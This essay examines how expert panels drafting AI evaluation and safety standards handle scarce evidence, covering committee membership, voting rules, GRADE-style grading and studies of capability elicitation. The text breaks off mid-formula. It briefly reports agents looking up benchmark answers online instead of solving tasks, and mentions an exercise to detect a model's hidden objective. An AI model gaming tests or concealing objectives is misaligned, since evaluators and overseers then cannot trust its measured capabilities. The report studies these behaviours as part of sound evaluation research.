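# How expert panels writing AI evaluation and safety standards weigh thin evidence against member consensus

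## What AI standards panels decide and why their evidence is thin

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as shaping a plug, testing a car's brakes or keeping a company's data secure. Committees of experts write these standards, and over the past decade some of these committees have started working on artificial intelligence. They now have to decide how evaluators should test what an AI model can do and what developers should do to keep it safe. Good studies of those practices are scarce, so a standards panel (any group of experts that drafts or approves a standard, guideline or best-practice document) often has to choose between waiting for evidence and writing down what its members believe.

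### Standards, laws and guidelines

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, and it need not be unanimous. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) reproduces the definition with a note that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. The definition requires consensus, while the note only recommends a basis in evidence, so a committee can approve a standard containing a rule that nobody has tested.

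Legislatures pass laws, and laws bind everyone they cover. A standard binds nobody on the day it comes out. Companies adopt it because customers expect it or because it saves them trouble. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, treat this as a virtue, since firms can try competing standards and keep the better ones. (They are arguing for private standards over government regulation of AI, though they concede that industry may capture the process.)

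Government guidelines are also voluntary, but an agency such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can invite comments on a draft, weigh them as it sees fit and publish, whereas a standards body has to bring its members to consensus. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST slide presentation, makes this distinction and treats government agencies as one of many stakeholder groups in standards work. Still, text often moves between guidelines and standards. Standards writers have cited NIST's guideline on AI risk management. Under a pilot called Zero Drafts, NIST also prepares a draft on a topic, gathers comments and submits the result to a standards body, so a committee can end up working from one agency's provisional advice.

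Some AI standards are technical and define terms, data formats or test procedures. Others cover management, such as how an organisation assigns responsibility and handles risk. Both kinds gain force after publication, when other parties refer to them. A buyer can write a standard into a contract, and a supplier who ignores it is then in breach. Public bodies can require bidders to conform to a standard, which makes a voluntary standard nearly mandatory for a company that sells mainly to governments.

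The European Union goes further by giving some standards legal effect. Its AI Act of 2024 states the requirements for high-risk AI systems in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to European standards organisations. Once the European Commission cites one of the resulting standards in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may instead demonstrate compliance in some other way, so *European standardization in flux*, by Hennessy and Mügge, goes too far when it says that high-risk systems must comply with the standards. But a company that departs from a standard has to make the whole case itself, and probably few will want to. Following a provision that a panel drafted on slight evidence can therefore become the easiest way to comply with the law.

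Five bodies do most of the work that matters for AI evaluation and safety:

- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI, and it has dozens of others, including a series on testing.
- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations. It drafts standards to support the AI Act.
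- IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that publishes its own standards. Hennessy and Mügge credit it with a longer history in AI standards than the European bodies or ISO and IEC.
- NIST is the US government's measurement institute, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models and writes voluntary guidance. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".
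- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and completed its first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British member.

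### Agreement, certainty and strength

For each practice a panel considers, three things are easy to confuse. Agreement is how many members accept the text and whether anyone keeps objecting. Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that the studies show the practice's true effect. Strength of recommendation is how firmly the panel chooses to tell users to follow the practice, from optional to mandatory.

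Any of these can change without the others. Members may split over a well-studied practice because it burdens only some of them. They may also have excellent evidence that a practice helps a little, and sensibly leave it optional. Medical panels that use the GRADE system rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, so readers can see when a strong recommendation rests on poor studies. The ISO definition requires a panel to reach agreement but sets no requirement for certainty.

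*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that stakeholders across the field agree on the need to monitor AI systems after release, but it describes the best practices, validated methods and even the common vocabulary for doing so as "nascent". Who should monitor, what they should measure and how often were still open questions. The paper draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's centre held in April and May 2025, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

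If those participants had sat as a panel and voted on a rule that every company shall monitor its AI systems after release, the vote might well have been unanimous, since people who attend workshops on monitoring probably favour it already. They would also have had a decent argument, because tests before release take place in controlled settings and models do not always perform the same way in the field. That argument supports some kind of monitoring, but certainty that any particular method reduces harm would be very low, because hardly anyone has validated the methods. A unanimous vote would not raise that certainty. The panel would still have to decide whether to require monitoring, recommend it, or only ask companies to report what they do.

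### Why the studies are missing

The evidence is thin partly because research moves more slowly than model releases. Rao and colleagues published about ten months after the last workshop, which is fairly quick for research, but developers kept releasing new models in that time. One participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve even human-subjects studies that qualify for exemption from full review. By the time a study of a testing practice appears, few people may still use the models it describes, and a panel has to guess whether the result applies to newer ones. Lane adds that AI standards will often trail the deployment of the technology. By then companies have settled into their own habits, and a panel that waits for better studies leaves those habits in place.

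Access to data is a separate obstacle. Workshop participants told NIST that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Privacy law and promises to business customers can stop even a willing company from sharing its activity logs. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Outside researchers who want to check an evaluation method often lack the same access. Developers do not have the full record either. They do not learn how a customer uses their model unless the customer keeps track and reports back, so some of the evidence is scattered and nobody has combined it.

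It is hard to measure whether a safety practice prevents harm, because harm that never happened leaves no record. Severe harms are also rare, so researchers comparing companies that follow a practice with companies that don't would need a great many companies or years to find a meaningful difference. Other harms are spread so thinly across thousands of people that no single case reveals them. Databases of AI incidents use different criteria, and one workshop participant thought they depend heavily on what the news covers.

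Researchers fall back on substitutes, usually scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. This raises the problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on the research blog of NIST's centre, complain that many evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured. A claim about mathematical reasoning may rest only on accuracy on one set of maths problems. They also list the causal effect of safeguards on real-world outcomes among the field's open questions. If a study finds that one way of prompting a model yields higher scores than another, a panel can use the finding only if it knows what the scores measure.

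Finally, researchers have tested few practices against an alternative. To learn whether a panel should require a practice, they would need to run evaluations with and without it, or compare it with a cheaper substitute, and see which results held up. Lane, looking at standards as a whole, finds no formal or shared method for measuring how developing them affects innovation and trust. She notes that full evaluations, especially randomised trials, can be expensive, though studies that use existing data can cost much less. She also quotes an earlier NIST plan, which observed that relatively few of SC 42's projects had focused on measurement and that none dealt with measuring how deployed AI systems affect society.

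NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 notice for draft guideline AI 800-2, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NIST called the practices in the draft preliminary and asked commenters which were established and which were still emerging. The report on monitoring followed in March. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft for comment until 22 February. That draft gives guidance on measuring uplift, the amount by which access to AI improves what a person can do.

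The slides on the standards landscape seem to conflict with this. In them, NIST sorts topics by readiness and puts methods and metrics for testing AI in the top group, which covers topics that are urgently needed and ready for standardisation. Datasets for testing are one group lower, among the topics that need more scientific work. Both positions can hold if "ready" means that experts could now agree on terms and procedures. Given what NIST has published elsewhere, it can hardly mean that someone has shown which procedures work best. A panel member who takes "ready for standardisation" to mean "well supported" will start the work overconfident.

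### The elicitation clause

An invented rule makes it easier to see what evidence a panel would want. Imagine that a draft standard contains this sentence, the elicitation clause:

> Before reporting that a model lacks a capability, the evaluator shall carry out capability elicitation.

Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to find out how well a model can perform. For example, a model might solve 8 of 40 chemistry problems at first, then 22 after the evaluator rewords the instructions and lets it reason for longer. A report based on the first run would badly understate the model's ability. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's best-practice document, warns of this error and also of overfitting, in which the evaluator tunes the prompts so closely to the test items that the score no longer reflects what the model can do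 in general. Evaluators usually guard against overfitting by tuning on one set of problems and reporting the score on another, which they have not looked at while tuning. If the model solves about half of the new problems, the gain was real, but if it solves only a fifth, the evaluator had just fitted the prompts to the first 40.

The clause is worth requiring only if several things are true. Evaluators who skip elicitation must wrongly report that models lack capabilities often enough to matter, and those errors must lead to bad decisions, such as releasing a model without a safeguard it needed. Elicitation by ordinary evaluators with ordinary budgets must catch a good share of the errors without creating many new ones. Competent evaluators must also roughly agree on what "carry out" means, because otherwise an evaluator could satisfy the rule by rewording a single prompt.

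A little arithmetic shows how these conditions pull against each other. Let w be the share of "lacks the capability" reports that are wrong without elicitation, r the share of those errors that elicitation catches, and f the share of correct reports that it spoils through overfitting. Let L be the loss from a missed capability, F the loss from a false alarm, and c the cost of one round of elicitation. The clause pays for itself, on average, if

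w × r × L > c + (1 − w) × f × F.

In a hypothetical case where 10 of every 100 reports are wrong and elicitation catches 6 of them, the clause is worthwhile if the loss from a missed capability is more than about 17 times the cost of a round of elicitation, leaving false alarms aside. If newer models do well with plain prompts, so that only 1 report in 100 is wrong, and elicitation still catches 60% of wrong reports, the threshold rises to about 167 times. A panel that relies on a sound study of last year's models could therefore reach the wrong decision this year.

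The comparison should also include a simpler alternative to the elicitation clause. A panel could forbid evaluators to write that a model "lacks" a capability and have them write that the model did not show it under the listed settings. This rule would cost almost nothing, and although it would not reveal hidden abilities, it would stop readers from mistaking a weak test for a strong one. The elicitation clause has to improve on this rule enough to justify its added expense.

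The limited evidence is mostly about w. NAAIMES refers evaluators to British work on cyber tasks in which larger evaluation budgets revealed higher success rates, so at least in that field a test with a small budget can miss real ability. That work does not establish how often this leads to a wrong report, either in cyber or in chemistry or persuasion. A panel would have less evidence on r and f. The Network advises using 70 to 80 per cent of the test items for tuning but calls this a rule of thumb, and it leaves open whether evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice. Experienced evaluators would probably vote for the clause anyway, because they have seen models fail a first attempt and pass a second.

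## Choosing who sits on the panel and who may vote

What happens to the elicitation clause depends a good deal on how many experienced evaluators have a vote. A standards panel settles that before anyone reads a study, when it decides whom to admit, whether to count votes by person, organisation or country, and what role to give the members who know most about evidence.

### Filling the seats and counting the votes

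Open membership lets anyone with an interest join, sometimes for a fee. It brings in people the organisers would not have thought of and gives the losing side less reason to complain that they weren't heard. It also favours whoever can pay staff to attend. A convenor who appoints the members can balance their backgrounds, check for conflicts of interest and make sure that some of them can read a study critically, but the convenor's own views then shape the panel. Appointed groups are also more stable. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, some of whom complained that efforts to include more people had slowed the work because newcomers and occasional participants kept reopening points on which the others had nearly agreed.

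Counting votes by person gives large delegations an advantage. Counting by organisation removes that advantage but gives a charity with two staff the same weight as a company with thousands of engineers. ISO and IEC count by country, which protects small countries and gives governments a reason to respect the result, but hides any split within a country.

The method of counting votes can easily decide the outcome, even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose 20 people consider the elicitation clause. Three testing companies have sent four people each, all in favour, and eight other organisations have sent one each, all against. The clause passes by 12 to 8 if each person has a vote, but fails by 8 to 3 if each organisation does. Now suppose the 20 people come from five countries, four from each, and four of the delegations each include three people from the companies. If each country has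 one vote and follows its delegation's majority, the clause passes by 4 to 1.

Panels also differ in the role they give evidence specialists, the members who find and grade studies. Some panels let them vote. This gives them standing in the discussion, but they are usually few, and a specialist who will vote on a rule may be tempted to grade the evidence to fit that vote. Other panels use them only as advisers, which keeps the grading separate from the bargaining but lets voters ignore the grades. In interviews, evidence specialists on World Health Organization panels have described their frustration at this. Some medical societies make an evidence specialist co-chair, alongside a subject expert. The specialist can then insist that the group look at the studies before trading opinions, without having to outvote anyone.

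### Who takes part in AI standards work

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, published the best-known figures on the membership of AI standards committees. *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who claimed to take part in JTC 21, the European committee drafting standards for the AI Act. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Universities and think tanks accounted for 16 per cent and civil society for 9 per cent.

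The group found most of these people by searching LinkedIn, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts above 200, so the sample missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200 members, between 39 and 68 per cent could work for companies and consultancies, depending on who the missing people were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who advertises their membership, which may be right, but nobody outside the committee can check it.

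Consultants looking for clients have more reason than most to mention the committee on a public profile, so the sample may contain too many of them.

The European Commission's two accounts of the membership do not match. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry had the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The membership may have changed, or the experts who answered the questionnaire may differ from those who did not. The label "independents" could also explain the difference. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample count as independent, the company share falls from 55 to 38 per cent with no change in membership.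 Only participants can access the questionnaire results, so outsiders cannot see how the task group defined independents.

Head counts matter most in the working groups, where individual experts draft text and try to reach consensus. National delegations vote on the finished draft, and each takes its position from a committee at home. Those committees also lean toward industry. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 30 industry members among 52 on the Dutch committee and two civil society members among 89 on the British one. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous participant described people from seven countries who voiced much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi of the same practice in ISO and IEC.

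When seven experts reach the same view separately, their agreement gives a reader some reason to believe it, even without a study. But if all seven are employees following one company's policy, their agreement gives little more reason than one member's opinion would.

Civil society groups can also take part. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and AI-generated media, joined through the British standards body in March 2026 and has since proposed definitions and evaluation methods for watermarking. It still describes those attending the meetings as overwhelmingly company representatives. The EU also pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. These organisations have no vote, but the small-business group convenes the working group on risk management, and the trade unions chair the task group on inclusiveness.

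Time is probably the scarcer resource. One person interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi contrasted well-paid company specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures. SC 42, the international AI committee, has 45 participating countries, but members from the Global South often abstain because they have been unable to follow the discussion. Some of the companies whose models matter most were also missing, and interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from this work.

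Large companies do not always get the standard they want. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described a strong push from American technology firms to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor of the corresponding European project. The Commission judged it unsuitable because it deals with risk to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. The dispute caused a delay of more than a year. An outside reviewer with the power to reject a text can evidently correct some of what an unbalanced committee produces, though the Commission was checking the text against the law, not against studies.

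### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, make consultants name their clients, and do more to balance the membership.

The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and it reviews each standard before giving it legal effect. It accepted that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Official Journal cites it, but argued that drafts and minutes do not, and that releasing them would harm the two bodies' commercial interests. In April the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) noted that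 the EU's Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The inquiry ended on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully and is working to involve more of civil society, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for greater transparency and suggested ways to do so. Her suggestions do not oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything. For now, readers of a draft can find out that national delegations agreed to it, but not who employs the people behind those delegations.

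### A packed meeting in 1980

A dispute over electrical tubing shows how far a company can go to influence a standard when membership is open. The US National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether the next edition should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects a building's electrical wires. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, had proposed the change, and one of the association's professional panels had approved it. The proposal still needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

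Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American producer of steel conduit, worked with other steel interests to recruit 230 people to become members and vote against the proposal. Allied's 155 recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted as instructed, the other members had favoured it by 390 to 164.

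The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Indian Head sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied argued that the law protected its campaign as an attempt to influence governments, since so many of them adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected that defence by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The majority held that a company may try to persuade a private standards body with evidence and argument, but is not immune from antitrust liability when it packs the body with voters who share its economic interest.

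The court noted a scientific basis for the concern that plastic conduit could give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires, though it did not decide whether the conduit was safe. The steel companies therefore had a credible case to make to the experts, but they chose to win the vote with people who mostly could not have followed the technical discussion.

### Developers writing their own standards

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, in which the companies being tested would have a large part in writing the tests. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on it with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the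 companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. By early December there was no public sign of a launch.

According to 李's Chinese-language account of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would write the criteria for which models need evaluation, help third parties test models before deployment, set rules for how developers report incidents, and decide who is qualified to work as an independent auditor. The working group was still debating whether the body should run tests itself. Meta and most developers of open models were not expected to be included in the first round, and the companies had not settled who could join. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

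There is a good case for letting developers do much of this work, because they hold unpublished data that outside researchers lack and know which tests break down in practice. They can also move faster than ISO, whose standards take 18 to 36 months. There may be no public alternative soon. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

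Critics object that companies will write tests they already pass. Cofone (2026) warns in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers are increasingly setting the standards by which others measure their systems. This can happen without bad faith. One participant in European standards work told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page, and whoever already has an internal policy can offer it as the first text. The elicitation clause could therefore end up defining "carry out" as whatever the largest developers do now. If their practice is cheap and shallow, the clause will catch few errors. If it needs a large engineering team, smaller rivals will struggle to comply, with no evidence that the extra expense improves the results. Some people in the industry already fear that the new body will shut out developers of open models.

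The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. But FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews its rules. The proposed AI body would have no equivalent oversight, which seems a more serious weakness than having developers on its panels. In November, an expert group convened by California's governor recommended instead that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

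The companies have promised to hire auditors before anyone has agreed on what those auditors should check. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists six firms, including all three founders of the planned body, that agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later. If the new body opens in 2027, it will certify auditors its founders have already hired.

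### Conflicts of interest and the evidence specialist's vote

The complaint to the Ombudsman included a proposal that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. The Commission is probably right about that rule, but medical panels have adopted less drastic ones.

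*Initial surgical management of injuries to the upper extremities* (Berk, Könsgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure behind a German guideline on severe injuries. Each participating organisation had one vote, whether it represented surgeons, nurses, ambulance staff or patients. Members with a moderate conflict of interest on a topic could discuss it but abstained from voting, and those with a high conflict were excluded from both. The evidence specialists attended the meeting only in a supporting role, but they had considerable influence beforehand because they searched the literature, graded the certainty of the evidence and helped the clinicians draft the recommendations.

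These rules limit what members with a stake in the outcome can do, but they cannot make up for a lack of studies. The specialists screened 2,498 records and found four eligible studies, three of them observational. The panel then adopted five recommendations, each with more than 95 per cent agreement. One was based on expert consensus alone.

An AI panel could borrow the rule on moderate conflicts. For the elicitation clause, an employee of a testing company stands to gain from compulsory elicitation, while a developer's employee may want to avoid the cost. Both know things the panel needs to hear, and both could explain them and then abstain. The rule would be harder to apply where countries vote, as in JTC 21, because the national position hides an individual's conflict, so each national committee would have to enforce the rule on its own members. In a small field, the panel might also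 run short of eligible voters, because many people who have tested advanced models work for developers or sell them services.

Canada's dispute over breast screening produced the opposite complaint, that the panel had kept subject experts too far from the decision. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care invited specialists to advise but not to vote. One expert told parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that advisers also had to sign a form forbidding them to disclose how the process worked. The expert refused to sign and worked with the evidence review team instead. According to the expert, the task force's working group interfered with that team and rejected its plan to focus on recent studies, as an American review had done by considering only research from 2016 onwards.

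A task force has reason to deny a vote to specialists who perform a procedure, since they may overrate it or earn money from it. It also has reason to keep using older studies, which include most of the large randomised trials of mammography. The specialists can reply that equipment and treatment have improved so much since those trials that the results no longer apply.

AI panels will face the same disagreement more sharply because models go out of use so quickly. An evidence specialist can judge how well an experiment supports its conclusion, but only someone who works with current models can say whether the conclusion still holds for those models. A panel that doesn't hear from both will probably misjudge the study. Panels would do better to have both agree on which studies to count as evidence before they know the results.

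## Finding and grading the evidence

Before the members can agree on which studies to count, they need a question for the studies to answer. The elicitation clause doesn't supply one because it is an instruction, and an experiment can't show that an instruction is true, only what happens when evaluators follow it.

### Turning the clause into a question

Medical panels build a question from four parts: the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes. For the elicitation clause, evaluators take the place of patients. A panel could ask whether independent evaluators with ordinary budgets, testing a current model, wrongly report that it lacks a capability less often when they use elicitation than when they use default settings.

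The practice itself is the hardest part to define. AISI counts several techniques as elicitation, including prompting a model to break a task into steps, giving it tools such as a command line, and choosing the best of several answers. Another is to put the model in a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and turns its output into actions. An evaluator can always try another technique. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there is no clear boundary and does not settle how much effort a test of dangerous capabilities deserves. A panel has to set a boundary, perhaps at two scaffolds and ten times the default computing budget, or it will treat studies of quite different practices as studies of the same one.

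The choice of alternative matters just as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25 per cent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, started from the largest budgets that evaluators typically use on those benchmarks, about 7 million and 16 million tokens, and found that going beyond them added only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points. The clause would therefore add almost nothing for evaluators who already use budgets at the top of the usual range, and perhaps a lot for those at the bottom. A panel can't tell which figure applies until it finds out what budgets evaluators use now.

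The panel wants the clause to lead to fewer wrong reports, few new false alarms, and better decisions about safeguards, at a bearable cost. A change in the test score is the easiest outcome to measure, but it isn't the clause's purpose. The panel should write down the outcomes it wants before the search, since it will find far more studies of scores than of anything else.

A search for "elicitation" alone would miss most of the relevant work, because NIST's draft guideline on benchmark evaluations calls it "performance optimisation" and other researchers write about inference scaling, test-time compute or scaffold effects. The literature is also large. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, started with 112,303 papers that mentioned language models and identified 18,574 that evaluated one. The median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. Only 18.4 per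 cent of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation, so even a simple rule such as "nothing older than a year" is hard to apply.

### How GRADE works

Once the panel has its studies, it has to say how far to trust them. Most of the medical panels that do this formally use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. In 2011 Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, in *GRADE guidelines*, set out the procedure. (They write of the "quality" of evidence; later GRADE texts call the same thing certainty.)

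The evidence specialist takes one outcome at a time and looks at all the studies that measured it. Randomised trials start at high certainty. Observational studies, in which researchers only watch what people choose to do, start at low. The specialist then considers five reasons for lowering the rating:

- Risk of bias: faults in how researchers ran the studies, such as losing track of many participants.
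- Inconsistency: results that differ widely for no reason anyone can find.
- Indirectness: people, practices or outcomes that differ from those in the panel's question.
- Imprecision: so little data that the true effect could be large or negligible.
- Publication bias: signs that disappointing results have stayed in a drawer.

A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. A rating can also go up, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the researchers found it despite likely biases that would tend to hide it.

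The result is one of four levels of certainty. At high certainty, the true effect is very likely close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, it is probably close but could be substantially different. At low certainty, a substantial difference is a real possibility, and at very low certainty, it is likely.

Guyatt and colleagues use the example of antibiotics for children with ear infections. Ten trials showed with high certainty that antibiotics cut the number of children still in pain after two to seven days from 257 to 185 per 1,000. Four trials inferred hearing after a month from a test of the eardrum, so the certainty rating fell to moderate for indirectness. Side effects such as vomiting and rashes affected 43 more children per 1,000, and this rating was also moderate because the size of the increase varied a lot between trials.

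The panel also decides which outcomes are critical to the decision, and the overall rating is the lowest rating among those outcomes. If pain and side effects are both critical, the overall certainty about antibiotics is moderate because the evidence on side effects is moderate, even if the evidence on pain is stronger.

### Three studies of elicitation

Several recent experiments are relevant to the elicitation clause. In one, Starace (2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*) ran five models through three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered predictions in advance and completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs. The largest difference between scaffolds was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where accuracy was 56 per cent with the worst scaffold and 84 per cent with the best. For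 GPT-5.5, the difference on the same questions was 6 percentage points.

Starace calculated the 28-point gap after leaving out many runs with Anthropic's models that a software fault had spoiled. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. He also subtracted the worst of three scaffolds' scores from the best, so even three equally good scaffolds would show some gap by chance. The weakest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which Starace treats as a flaw because he wanted to isolate the effect of the scaffold's structure. This matters less to the panel, because its definition of elicitation includes changing the tools.

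McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task in each condition. Larger budgets helped most where the usual budget was small. They added about 12 points on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and FrontierMath, but only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The FrontierMath sample had 12 tasks, so one more solution raises the score by about 8 points.

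Their scoring was generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any of them was right. In half the attempts, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was correct, which a user with an unsolved problem could not do. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points instead of 15.5. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

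In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. They also read the logs and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. They had to discard one scaffold's results because it had leaked data. A higher score after elicitation can therefore mean that the evaluator has made it easier for the model to cheat.

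A panel should leave out one of the largest experiments in this area. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses, but he measured safety properties such as bias and flattery, which the clause doesn't cover. His results still give a reason to be careful with averages. Two of his three scaffolds moved the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the flattery test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If elicitation affects models this unevenly, an average gain is weak evidence of how much the next model will gain.

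### Grading the clause

The weakest claim is that elicitation can substantially raise scores on some tests. The evidence for it starts at high certainty because Starace and McFadyen and colleagues gave each model the same tasks under every condition, so differences between tasks or models can't explain the gains. It seems fair to take off one level for the missing runs and the generous scoring, which leaves moderate certainty. AISI's cyber results also support the claim, since success rose steadily with each doubling of the budget, much as a drug's effect grows with the dose.

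The panel can be less sure how much elicitation would add on a test that nobody has studied. The gains range from almost nothing to 28 points, for reasons that are only partly clear, so the rating drops one level for inconsistency. It drops another for imprecision, to low, despite the thousands of runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their rankings would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of a model together with its scaffold scored at least 0.94, but rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an endless supply of similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10 to the scores for models alone, because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. For a general claim about elicitation, the true sample size is therefore closer to two or three than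 to the 21,730 runs. Nine of the 22 benchmarks come from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, so a panel shouldn't count the two papers as independent.

None of these studies counted wrong reports. The nearest evidence is AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which found that about 8 per cent of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have been wrong to say the model could not do those tasks. But evaluators seldom report on single tasks, and a report on a model's overall cyber ability may still be correct even if the model fails 8 per cent of tasks for lack of budget. The testers were also specialists with private tasks. The evidence is rated very low, after a reduction of two levels for indirectness and one for imprecision.

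Better evidence would have to cover two error rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what an evaluator learns when an attempt to draw harmful output from a model fails, and the reasoning carries over to capabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure succeeds on a model that has the ability, and q₀ the chance that it seems to succeed on one that doesn't. After n independent failures, the odds that the model has the ability change by the factor

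((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

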